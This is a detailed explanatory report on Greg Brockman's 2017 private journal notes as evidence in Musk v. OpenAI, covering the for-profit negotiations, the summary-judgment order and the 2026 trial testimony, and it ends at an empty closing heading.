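# Greg Brockman's 2017 notes in Musk v. OpenAI

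## The 2017 negotiations, the lawsuit and how the notes became public

Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the president of the AI company OpenAI, kept private notes on his laptop. In 2017 OpenAI's founders argued over whether to turn their nonprofit into a business and how much of it Elon Musk should own and run. Brockman's notes from those months record what he wanted from the dispute and what he thought it would be wrong to do to Musk. Musk sued in 2024, and his lawyers obtained the notes in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. In January 2026 a federal judge quoted them when she refused to end the case before trial.

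Musk accused Brockman and Sam Altman, another co-founder, of assuring him that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit while they secretly planned the opposite. Emails could show the assurances, but Musk also had to prove what the two men privately intended, which was much harder. The notes mattered because Brockman had written down some of those intentions.

The other two founders in the 2017 negotiations were Musk, who also runs Tesla and SpaceX, and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. Musk and Altman co-chaired the nonprofit. Brockman and Sutskever ran the technical work and mostly negotiated as a pair, signing a joint email "Greg & Ilya". Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, carried messages between him and OpenAI and later sat on its board.

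### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation, 2015 to 2025

Most of the agreed chronology comes from the January 15, 2026 order by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland, California. FindLaw hosts the text online as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The judge treated the order's background facts as undisputed unless she noted otherwise, but acknowledged that the two sides frame them differently.

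The founders set up OpenAI in December 2015 because they believed "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do. Their founding documents ruled out private gain and committed OpenAI to seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit. In its motion asking the judge to end the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) quoted the open-source clause with two further words, "when applicable", which are missing from the judge's quotation. The words matter somewhat because Musk says that open-sourcing was a condition of his gifts. Musk was not especially attached to the pure nonprofit structure at the start. In a November 2015 email published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), he told Altman it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit"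 (a C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders).

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for its office lease from September 2016 to September 2020. Excluding rent, he gave about $25 million, or roughly five quarterly payments. He gave the money indirectly, first through YC.org, a charity that received donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds, accounts at Vanguard and Fidelity whose holders can recommend grants but no longer own the money. OpenAI put its total charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at $133.2 million, so Musk's share was a little under 30%. Musk put his donations at about $100 million in a March 2023 tweet, which is included in a collection of trial exhibits on Hugging Face.

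Musk stopped the quarterly payments in 2017 after he began to suspect, as he later testified, that he was being "swindled". He kept paying the rent, including just under $10 million after he left the board, and made his last payment on September 14, 2020. So any money Musk gave because of assurances he received in late 2017 was mostly rent.

The assurances grew out of a worry about capital. On July 12, 2017, Sutskever emailed Musk and Brockman a plan for building AGI. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs, the processors used to train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible, and from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. Hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, though he thought the total could stay under $10 billion. A day later Brockman told Zilis that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that the nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. On July 21 Brockman proposed to Musk that a for-profit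 company take over from 2018. On August 11 an OpenAI system beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote to the others, "This is the triggering event." OpenAI selected these messages for publication, and redacted parts of them, while fighting Musk in court. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the others conceived the for-profit without his knowledge.

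Over the following weeks the founders negotiated ownership and control, with Musk asking for a majority of the equity and initial control of the company. On September 15, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. was registered as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which the founders called a "b-corp". OpenAI says that Musk told his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, to create it as the proposed future structure of OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers does not mention this company in her order's account of 2017. She wrote that Musk insisted throughout on OpenAI remaining a "philanthropic endeavor". Both can be true, since a public benefit corporation can have a philanthropic purpose as well as shareholders, but a reader of the order alone would not guess that Musk had registered one.

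### The emails of September 20 and 21, 2017

The negotiations broke down five days after the registration. At 2:08 p.m. on September 20, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They also admitted that the thought of financial returns in two or three years had kept them from pressing the issue of control.

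Musk replied nine minutes later, telling them to "either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for someone else's startup. In a second message he said he was not demanding that they accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table".

Altman replied, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The judge dates this reply to September 21, which is safer than OpenAI's date. OpenAI puts the reply and both of Musk's messages at 2:17 p.m. on September 20. That cannot be right, because *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Tech Emails' transcription of the court-released correspondence, puts Musk's second message at 3:08 p.m.

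Brockman's answer reached Musk through Zilis. In the judge's account, Brockman told her that he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure", and Altman told her he was happy to keep the nonprofit and continue supporting it. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Zilis wrote up her conversation with Altman two days after the "Honest Thoughts" email and reported that he admitted losing a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever during the negotiations. The replies about the nonprofit are a large part of what Musk later called fraud. They are brief, and neither man said how long he meant to keep the nonprofit or ruled out changing it later, which left a lot of room to argue about what they intended.

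### Musk's exit and the lawsuit

OpenAI remained a nonprofit over the winter. On January 31, 2018, Musk wrote that it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that night that OpenAI's best tool was "the moral high ground", and that to keep it they must try their best to remain a nonprofit. Musk's preferred solution was to attach OpenAI to Tesla. The judge places that proposal among the 2017 discussions in one passage and in February 2018 in another, citing the same exhibit for both. OpenAI's account places it after the September breakdown, which favors the later date.

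Musk resigned from the board on February 20, 2018, effective the next day according to OpenAI's motion, and agreed to keep donating and advising. On August 31 Altman sent him draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, but Musk did not respond. OpenAI (2025), its April counterclaims against Musk, says the partnership was formed under Delaware law on September 19, 2018. OpenAI announced it publicly on March 11, 2019. Investors and employees would get a "capped return", though the cap was above $250 billion. Musk, who had received a draft of the announcement, asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. OpenAI then moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the new entity, and in July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the cap was or how much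 had left the nonprofit.

Musk first sued in California state court on February 29, 2024, and dropped that case in June, the day before a hearing. He filed the federal suit, *Musk v. Altman*, in August. It eventually contained 26 claims against OpenAI and its executives, many of which the judge dismissed. Musk dropped a claim for breach of an implied contract in October 2025. Four claims remained for the first phase: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment.

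That same month OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, the type of company the founders had discussed in 2017, when Musk was still involved. The nonprofit took a 26% stake and Microsoft 27%. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI described the nonprofit as still in control and valued its stake at about $130 billion.

### What Musk had to prove

A charitable trust is property given for a specific charitable purpose that the recipient is legally bound to serve. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one, so Musk had to show that his money came with conditions. He said the conditions were that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. OpenAI maintained that he had set no such conditions.

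Promissory fraud means making a promise without intending to keep it, in order to get someone to act on it. California courts treat a promise as implying that the speaker intends to keep it, so someone who meant the promise when making it does not commit fraud by later changing their mind. Brockman's state of mind in the autumn of 2017 was direct evidence on the question of intent but had much less to do with whether Musk's gifts carried conditions.

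Musk also had to meet the statute of limitations, which gave him three years to sue for fraud from when he discovered it or should have. Because he sued in August 2024, his claim was on time only if he neither knew nor had reason to know of the alleged fraud before August 2021. Musk said he discovered it in 2023. OpenAI said he knew enough in 2017, or at the latest in 2019.

OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a claim without trial because no material fact is in real dispute. The judge had to view the evidence in favor of Musk, who opposed the request. If a note could reasonably be read in two ways, she had to allow for the reading that helped him.

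### The notes as a document

The fullest description of Brockman's journal is Ben Cohen's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*, published in the Wall Street Journal in May 2026, during the trial. Brockman began the journal in 2010, while deciding what to study in college, and kept it while working at the payments company Stripe and then at OpenAI. Musk's lawyers had hundreds of pages of it. Brockman testified that he wrote "as I was thinking through decisions or when very important things happened". When OpenAI's lawyer asked what audience he wrote for, he answered "Myself". He also testified that he stopped writing about OpenAI in the journal in 2023 but, according to Cohen, did not say why.

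The form of the notes supports Brockman's description of them as private thinking aloud, though he had an obvious interest in describing them that way. The extracts that OpenAI published are in lower case and break off mid-thought. They mix his own reflections with minutes of conversations, in which lines are labeled "sam", "ilya" or "gdb" (Brockman's initials). Some passages paraphrase another person without a label, so it takes some care to work out whose opinion a sentence records.

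Musk's lawyers call the notes a "diary", which suggests confession, while OpenAI's lawyers call them a "journal", which sounds more like a place to work through a problem. Gonzalez Rogers wrote "personal files" and "electronic notes", and put "diary" in quotation marks as Musk's word. The labels became enough of an issue at trial that one of Musk's lawyers corrected himself mid-question, Cohen reports, saying "Let me go back to your diary -- your journal, excuse me."

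### How the passages became public

OpenAI filed its motion for summary judgment on October 17, 2025, with large parts of the public version redacted. OpenAI argued that there was no evidence the co-founders had misled Musk in 2017. Musk's lawyers responded with exhibits that included several of Brockman's notes and his sworn deposition about them. The notes of November 6, 2017, which became the most disputed, were Exhibit 43.

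At the hearing on January 7, 2026, Gonzalez Rogers said that a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not convert to a for-profit, but she did not formally rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). Her written ruling of January 15 quoted the notes at some length. A footnote in it granted the parties' joint request to keep material under seal but did not list the documents covered.

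Accounts of the unsealing conflict. On January 16 OpenAI complained that Musk had published "snippets" of the journal in a court filing, and printed longer extracts in reply, so at least some of the text was public by then. A post about the ruling on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World said the diary was still under seal, except for what the judge had quoted. On January 20 Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, reported that the diary and the deposition had emerged in newly unsealed filings "in recent days". Another post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World also describes the unsealed exhibits, including journal entries, as filed. Briefly's *Diary entries, text messages, and late-night emails* reports that the whole release came to more than 100 documents.

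Most likely, the parties' briefs and the ruling came out first and the exhibits followed within days, while most of the hundreds of pages stayed private. It is still unclear exactly when Musk's lawyers filed their opposition, which must have been between October 17 and the January 7 hearing, and when the unsealed exhibits reached the public docket. Gonzalez Rogers had said she would reconsider sealing if the same documents became trial exhibits. The November 6 entry became trial Exhibit 161 in May 2026.

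## The August and September 2017 notes on Musk's terms and Brockman's money

In September 2017, while the founders were still planning a for-profit company together, Brockman took notes on a call with Musk and Sutskever. Musk's lawyers quoted a few words from those notes in court, and said Musk had demanded that a new company serve the nonprofit's mission and that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". On January 16, 2026, OpenAI published the surrounding lines. In them, Musk says the matter is his top priority for the coming weeks. He says the founders have to work out how to get from a nonprofit to "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp", and must not "lose moral high ground" in the process.

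Musk's lawyers supplied the word "remain." It makes the phrase describe what OpenAI already was and should stay, whereas in the notes Musk is describing the company OpenAI would become. He ends the call by promising to look into "the whole B-corp thing" the next day and get it under way. Musk's lawyers did acknowledge in the same paragraph that the founders had discussed a for-profit arm, but a reader would assume that Musk was the one resisting it. Gonzalez Rogers used "remain" in the same way in her order.

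The uncut notes do show Musk's concern for a charitable purpose, and OpenAI overstates its case in two places. It says that Sutskever, not Musk, suggested tying the for-profit to the mission, but Musk had called the new company essentially philanthropic before Sutskever offered any view. OpenAI also says that Musk agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", in which a nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation. In the notes, Sutskever mentions keeping the nonprofit alongside an ordinary company but likes this less because the company would not be "beholden". He prefers a new entity bound to the mission, and Musk agrees that this sounds better. Musk wants the nonprofit to survive "in some form", but nobody on the call says it should control anything.

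OpenAI doesn't give the exact date of the call, but it says Musk's side registered the public benefit corporation shortly afterwards, so the call must have come before the registration on September 15. A text Musk sent to Zilis and others that month fits this order. "We should get going on creating the OpenAI B Corp," he wrote, "as I promised Greg and Ilya". *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), techyes' copy of The Verge's running list of trial exhibits, includes the text.

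The call weakens Musk's charitable trust claim more than his fraud claim. If staying a nonprofit was a condition of his gifts, he was ready to drop it in September 2017. His best answer is that agreeing to a conversion he would lead is different from agreeing to one that left him out. The fraud claim depends on the others' assurances, after the talks collapsed on September 20, that they would carry on with the nonprofit. Musk could have been misled by those assurances even if he had wanted a for-profit two weeks earlier.

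### Who would own and control the company

The talks collapsed over equity and control. In August, Zilis met Brockman and Sutskever and sent Musk a list of open questions, which techyes summarizes. Brockman was fairly set on an equal split of the equity. He and Sutskever could accept Musk putting in less time and having less control, or more time and more control, but not less time and more control. They insisted on an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, and they wanted power over the company distributed after the first two or three years. Musk replied, "This is very annoying," and told Zilis to encourage Brockman and Sutskever to start their own company.

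Later in August, Birchall told Musk that he had held off on the usual $5 million quarterly donation and asked whether to keep doing so. Musk said yes, weeks before his September 20 ultimatum.

Brockman and Sutskever then gave up the equal split. In September, Birchall sent Musk a tidied version of the ownership table that "Ilya and Greg are proposing". It gave Musk 51.20% and Altman, Sutskever and Brockman 11.01% each, which left just under 16% for employees. Brockman sent Musk a proposed table that month, in an exchange that also covered how much each founder could invest, and Musk answered that they were "pushing too hard".

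They also disagreed about the board. Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one for each of the other founders. Musk wanted to appoint four members. If the other three founders kept one seat each, this would have given Musk a majority instead of a tie. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members or more.

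OpenAI says Musk told the others that he needed and deserved majority equity, and that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. According to OpenAI, he had been burned before by not having full control, and he talked about his children controlling AGI when the founders discussed succession. OpenAI printed no notes to support these details, so for now we have only its word for them. The demand for a majority has better support, because the table Birchall sent gave Musk a majority.

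### "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

Brockman wrote the more damaging passage for himself. As quoted in the order on FindLaw, it begins, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He asks whether Musk is the "glorious leader" he would pick, writes that they have a real chance to make this happen, and then asks, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" After an ellipsis in the order, he writes that accepting Musk's terms "nukes two things", which are "our ability to choose" and "the economics". He adds in parentheses after the first that perhaps they could overrule Musk.

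"Get out from Elon" could mean escaping Musk's control or forcing him out of OpenAI. The remark about Musk's terms favors the first meaning, because Brockman is weighing what he and Sutskever would lose by working under him. At trial, Brockman called the moment "a fork in the road". Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) describes the options as letting Musk take total control or going ahead and raising capital as a for-profit. Local News Matters presents the choice as one between profit and nonprofit. The reference to Musk's terms fits Sherwood's version better, since those were terms for a for-profit company. If Sherwood is right, staying a nonprofit was not one of the options, and the passage reveals little about how Brockman felt about the nonprofit a month later.

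In an undated journal passage quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Brockman also questioned whether he and his colleagues should be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI". He weighed this concern against Musk's fame, resources and good sense of what to work on.

Brockman did not explain in the quoted lines what he meant by "the economics", but the ownership proposals suggest one meaning. The arithmetic here is this report's own and ignores dilution, the shrinking of existing stakes when a company issues new shares. With 11% of the company, Brockman would have a $1 billion stake if the company were worth about $9.1 billion (1 ÷ 0.11). With an equal four-way split and nothing set aside for employees, he would hold 25%, and the company would need to be worth $4 billion. If employees kept their share of just under 16%, each founder would get about 21%,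 and the company would need to be worth about $4.7 billion. Giving Musk a majority would therefore roughly double the company value needed for Brockman's stake to reach $1 billion.

This shows the scale of the difference, but not necessarily what Brockman was calculating, because the 11% figure comes from September and he may have written the passage before anyone had proposed it.

OpenAI did not address the passage in its January 16 post, although the judge had quoted it the day before. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* (2026) noted the omission at the time. OpenAI presented the post as "just a few examples" of what Musk had left out, so it had not promised a full reply. Still, it printed long extracts to restore the context of other passages, but none for the one about Brockman's money.

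### The $30 billion stake

Musk's side reads the passage as evidence of self-enrichment. The Information reported that his lead lawyer at trial, Steven Molo, contrasted it with the founding documents, which describe OpenAI as "not organized for the private gain of any person". Brockman had already conceded in his deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026).

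Questioned by Molo on May 4, 2026, Brockman confirmed that he held a stake in OpenAI worth close to $30 billion and had put in no money to get it. The stake makes him one of the company's largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Molo also showed the jury a 2015 email in which Brockman asked Marissa Mayer, then the head of Yahoo, for a donation and said he would give $100,000 himself. Brockman acknowledged that he never did, but when Molo asked, "You lied?", he disputed the word.

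Molo then turned to the journal. Brockman explained that a billion dollars would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo replied that he had received thirty times that. He had Brockman confirm that he owed fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, meaning he was legally obliged to put its interests ahead of his own, and asked whether he had given back the extra $29 billion. Brockman struggled to answer directly before conceding that he had not, Local News Matters reported. According to Sherwood News, he also said that he had asked Altman how to donate his money, and that Altman had said he would get back to him.

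Molo then turned to OpenAI's deals with the chip company Cerebras and the cloud provider CoreWeave. Brockman had a financial interest in both companies. He said he took part in the discussions about the deals and believed he had disclosed his stakes to Zilis. He offered no proof that he had told Musk.

Brockman's main defense was that the nonprofit was itself wealthy. He testified that its stake in the business was worth as much as $200 billion, which made it one of the best-resourced charities in the world. If that stake was still 26%, as it was in October 2025, the whole company was worth about $770 billion and Brockman owned roughly 4% of it. That was much less than the 11% under discussion in 2017, but the company was far larger than it needed to be for his stake to reach $1 billion.

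The $29 billion question was effective in court but weak evidence about 2017. Brockman had asked himself how to reach a billion dollars, but he had not promised anyone he would stop there. The size of his stake in 2026 cannot show what he intended nine years earlier, when nobody knew what OpenAI would be worth. Musk also knew about Brockman's financial interest, because he had received a table showing Brockman's 11.01% and had read Brockman's admission of that interest in the "Honest Thoughts" email.

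The passage is much better evidence of motive. Brockman wanted to be very rich, saw Musk's terms as an obstacle to what he called "the economics", and wanted a way out. A jury could reasonably consider that when deciding whether to believe what he later told Musk about the nonprofit. But a nonprofit would not make him a billionaire either, so he could have sincerely given up on the money when he offered to continue with the nonprofit.

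### When Brockman wrote it

How much the passage helps Musk also depends on its date. Gonzalez Rogers dated it to September 2017, and Fortune (2026) gave the same month just before Brockman testified. Of the two courtroom reports, Local News Matters dates the entry to August 2017 and Sherwood News to August 21, 2018. The year in the Sherwood report must be a slip, because by then Musk had left the board and Brockman no longer had to decide whether to accept his terms.

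Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, gives the account most harmful to Brockman, saying he wrote the line "just days after" telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. But Altman and Brockman gave those assurances on or after September 21. If Brockman wrote the line on August 21, he wrote it a month earlier, while the founders were openly bargaining over a for-profit. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses co-founder on billions in OpenAI trial* (2026) also places the entry during discussions about creating a for-profit subsidiary.

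August 21, 2017 is the most likely date. Even if the judge's month is right, the sequence Atkins describes is doubtful, because Brockman was still deciding whether to accept Musk's terms, which Musk withdrew on September 20, before the assurances. However, the order has an ellipsis before the remark about Musk's terms, so the two parts of the quotation may come from different days.

Atkins may have conflated this passage with a later one. In November, days after a meeting at which Brockman and Altman had again told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". The later passage better supports the charge that he reassured Musk and then turned privately to money.

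## The November 2017 notes on the commitment to the nonprofit

On November 6, 2017, nearly seven weeks after the for-profit talks collapsed, Brockman and at least one colleague met Musk to talk about money. Cohen reports that Brockman typed notes before and after the meeting. Musk's lawyers later took many of their most damaging quotations from these notes.

Musk's lawyers read the notes as proof that his co-founders "secretly had other plans". At trial, according to Local News Matters, Molo suggested that Brockman and Altman were considering how to get out of their commitment to the nonprofit even as they made it. OpenAI says Brockman was weighing a particular set of demands from Musk, which he and Sutskever rejected because accepting them would have been deceptive.

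### Musk's terms for a commitment

According to OpenAI, Zilis delivered Musk's demands in early October. He wanted Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for some period, and signing a non-solicit, a promise not to recruit an organization's staff away. They considered this but never agreed. They doubted the nonprofit could raise enough money and worried that Musk would remain free to start a competitor. They also asked Zilis whether a b-corp with Musk was still possible. She answered that Musk thought it could be, but not for another six to nine months.

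OpenAI published no document setting out these terms, though other evidence supports part of the story. In his September ultimatum, Musk asked for "a firm commitment to stay". Zilis then told him that Brockman and Sutskever knew they would have to guarantee not to "go off doing something else", according to techyes. So among these people, "commit" could already mean staying. Brockman testified that Musk put conditions on further donations and that he did not accept them, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. The only evidence for the two extra board seats is OpenAI's own account.

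### Before the meeting

OpenAI's extracts from the November 6 entry begin with a conversation among Altman, Sutskever and Brockman about how to handle Musk, who by then was pressing them to merge OpenAI into Tesla. Altman suggests telling Musk that they want to do OpenAI and that he is welcome to do his own AI work inside Tesla. Sutskever leans toward the b-corp but says his preferences are "not set in stone" and that he "can be made happy in the non-profit world". Altman says he mainly wants the other two to be motivated. If the nonprofit won't make them happy, he says, "let's figure out the b-corp".

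That last remark is evidence against Altman as well as Brockman. In September Altman had told Musk that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and less than seven weeks later he was willing to drop it if his colleagues wanted to. He describes his own views as "weakly held", which falls well short of both enthusiasm and a secret plan.

Brockman then had breakfast with Sutskever and wrote, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp." Musk's lawyers quoted this as proof of the hidden plan but left out what followed, where Brockman wrote that they also wanted to get back to work and that "it's not super clear how we get there". He had a strong preference but no plan for acting on it. This matters to the fraud claim because a person can intend to stay with a nonprofit while wishing it were a company.

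OpenAI quotes two more fragments to show that the nonprofit was still under consideration. In one, Brockman writes that they "would have preferred the b-corp" but would choose the nonprofit over Tesla. The other ranks three options: a b-corp with an "appropriate control structure", a "non-profit w/ lots of funding", and quitting to do their own thing. The list shows that Brockman took the nonprofit seriously, but it helps OpenAI less than OpenAI supposes, because the nonprofit was his second choice and only with a lot of funding. If the funding didn't come, the only other option he listed was to leave.

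### "Cannot say that we are committed"

Later in the entry, Brockman works out what to tell Musk. He writes that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie."

Musk's lawyers introduced these words by saying that Brockman "privately fretted about concealing their plans". They left out the next lines, in which he drafts what he thinks they should say instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". With those lines included, Brockman is looking for a statement that would not be false. He is giving a reason not to make a promise, and that is not evidence that he made one.

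Brockman wrote "cannot say" while preparing for a meeting with Musk, and his account of the meeting comes later in the entry. Fortune mistakenly has him writing the line after the meeting, in which it says he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. That order would make the line close to a confession.

OpenAI's explanation of "committed" is plausible, given how Musk and Zilis had used the word, but it helps OpenAI's case less than the company wants. Brockman says that doing a b-corp would turn the statement into a lie, and he does not say this about quitting or poaching staff. Whether he meant Musk's whole package or just the ordinary meaning of the phrase, he did not think he could honestly tell Musk that the question of structure was settled. OpenAI nearly concedes this when it says that Brockman and Sutskever felt it would be deceptive to accept the terms and later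 create a for-profit without Musk's approval.

His doubts about the money were reasonable. He put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at up to $150 million, and its tax return for 2017 shows revenue of around $33 million, so the nonprofit might have had to raise four or five times as much in a year. He hoped that two coming projects, a robot hand and a five-a-side version of the Dota 2 system, would leave them in a "totally diff world" with donors. But he also wrote that more dollars wouldn't make them move faster "right now", so the need for capital that OpenAI stresses, though real, was not yet urgent.

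### "We want him out"

After a stray line reading "policy gradients" (a method of training AI systems), Brockman writes that he is "not feeling so great about all of this" and that "the true answer is that we want him out".

OpenAI says that in early November the founders privately considered removing Musk from the board. It says they did not want to join Tesla, that he seemed likely to start a competitor there whatever they did, and that his departure would have ended the deadlock over control. Brockman gave a similar account at trial. Wired's report *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me* describes his testimony that he, Sutskever and Altman considered voting Musk off, and that he and Sutskever decided it felt "wrong". Another line in the entry supports this account. In it, Brockman records Sutskever's feeling that they "morally should not be kicking elon out" and should try to make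 the nonprofit work.

The board explanation fits these words well, but it is not especially comforting. By OpenAI's own account, removing Musk would have made it easier to find a structure for raising capital, so his removal and the creation of a for-profit were connected. He was about to meet with them without knowing that they had discussed either one in those terms.

Brockman next records a conversation with Zilis, Musk's go-between, who asked how they were going to "raise the billions in the non-profit". Her doubt that charity could pay for AGI supports OpenAI's claim that Musk's staff knew about the preference for a b-corp.

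The next passage gives OpenAI the most trouble. Brockman writes that he "can't see us turning this into a for-profit without a very nasty fight". He thinks about the office they are sitting in. Musk paid the rent on it, and in 2016, according to techyes, he insisted that everyone treat it as a Musk Foundation building and that Altman's name stay off the lease. If it came to a fight, Brockman writes, Musk would "correctly" say that the others had ended up being dishonest about "still wanting to do the for profit just without him".

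One defense is that Brockman was imagining the future. He pictures a conversion and how Musk would describe it, and OpenAI did not convert while Musk was on the board. This defense is fair but incomplete, because "correctly" is Brockman's own judgment and "still wanting" describes a wish he already had. Zilis's knowledge of the preference for a b-corp doesn't help much either, because the objection in Musk's imagined story is to the words "just without him", and OpenAI does not say that anyone told Musk that part. OpenAI says that "no one ever lied to Elon", which denies making false statements but doesn't address whether anyone withheld information from him.

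The January 15 order on FindLaw includes concealment and nondisclosure in California's definition of fraud, although a person must generally have had a duty to speak. Of all the lines in the entry, this one most directly supports the argument by Musk's side that Brockman knew he was withholding something important.

### The meeting with Musk

At this point OpenAI's post, which accuses someone else of leaving things out, cuts the extract with "[...]" and resumes with Musk's response, "he was like, ok." The missing lines probably include what Brockman and his colleagues said to Musk, which Musk must establish to prove fraud.

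The judge's order seems to fill part of the gap. She quotes a sentence that OpenAI's extracts from the same exhibit leave out, in which Brockman reports telling Musk that they "wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there". It would fit just before Musk's reply, which is all about fundraising. It is also close to the statement Brockman had drafted beforehand, but without the "concerns". He may have mentioned those too, or even the b-corp, in lines that neither the judge nor OpenAI quoted. Those lines are less likely to include an outright promise to stay a nonprofit, because Musk's lawyers had the exhibit and a strong reason to quote such a promise.

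It is also unclear who spoke to Musk. In one passage, the judge writes that Brockman and Sutskever presented fundraising strategies to him that November. In another, she writes that Brockman and Altman had told Musk they remained committed to the nonprofit, though she may be referring to September. The difference matters because Altman was a defendant and Sutskever was not. The word "committed" is the judge's paraphrase and does not appear in the sentence she quotes about the meeting.

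In Brockman's notes, Musk's reply was both discouraging and friendly. Musk said he had tried to win over Bill Gates, who never even came by the office, and that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash contributions. He said donors would "run to the hills" when they saw "the $10B", and that either he or Brockman was "not based in reality". But he told them to go ahead, offered to give up some of his own title if a donor wanted a fancy one, and said he wanted to learn from them if they succeeded.

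The $10 billion figure helps OpenAI. Musk knew roughly how much the others thought they needed, and he thought donors would never give it. He therefore had reason to suspect that the structure would eventually have to change. But he may have expected the answer to be Tesla, not a company he had no part in.

Brockman wrote that this was "definitely the best this meeting could have gone", since they now had a goal and a chance to beat Musk at something he was great at. He also wrote, "if we fail, well, we'll deal with it then." He seems to have sincerely meant to try fundraising for the nonprofit and not to have decided what would happen if it failed.

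### "Wrong to steal the non-profit"

At the end of the published part of the entry, Brockman writes that he has had "another realization", that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from" Musk, by which he means "to convert to a b-corp without him". This line came closest to Musk's slogan that the defendants "stole a charity". Brockman calls such a conversion "pretty morally bankrupt" and adds that Musk is "really not an idiot".

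TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Brockman said at trial that the context was whether to throw Musk off the board. Lopatto, who had been struck by the line when Molo read it out, was willing to believe him. The explanation does make sense of the talk of stealing, since a charity does not belong to its donors and nobody could literally steal it from Musk, but the others could have taken away his place in running it.

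Still, Brockman himself explained the word as referring to conversion. The two readings are compatible, because voting Musk off the board would have been an obvious way to convert without him. The context OpenAI supplied is relevant, but it does not show that the line was only about a board seat.

On intent, the line is less damaging to Brockman than it sounds in isolation. He was writing for himself after a meeting that had gone well, and he described conversion without Musk as something he ought not to do. People do things they think are wrong, but this is a strange way to record a plan. The line is more damaging on what he understood, because he could hardly claim later that it had never occurred to him that Musk would have a grievance. His own standard may not condemn what OpenAI eventually did, because Musk had resigned and received draft terms by the time it announced a for-profit arm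 in 2019.

### "Making the billions"

Brockman returned to the subject within a week. In a passage headed "our plan", he wrote that "making the billions" would be nice, and that they had been thinking that "maybe we should flip to a for profit". Lopatto, who heard a slightly different version in court, dates this to six days after the meeting, which would be November 12. Her version includes the words "making money for us sounds great and all".

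Brockman told Molo that he had been expressing frustration, not describing a plan. Molo asked whether he had rehearsed that answer, and he said no. When OpenAI's lawyer returned to the passage, Brockman connected it to unsuccessful fundraising. Lopatto found this explanation "somewhat less believable" than his account of the "steal" line.

The fundraising explanation has some support. In the November 6 entry, Brockman attributes to Zilis a question in which "the billions" means the money OpenAI has to raise. If he used the phrase the same way a few days later, he may have meant that it would be nice for OpenAI to earn what donors would not give. "For us" could then mean the organization, though few jurors would first take it that way after hearing "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

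The timing is harder to explain. Brockman left the meeting with a new fundraising goal, and six days is very little time for that effort to fail. OpenAI itself says that by mid-January Musk was congratulating them on a successful fundraise. The heading "our plan" also seems inconsistent with Brockman's testimony that there was no plan. But people don't usually write "maybe" when they record a decision, and the quoted fragments don't show what else he put under the heading.

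### What the founders told Musk

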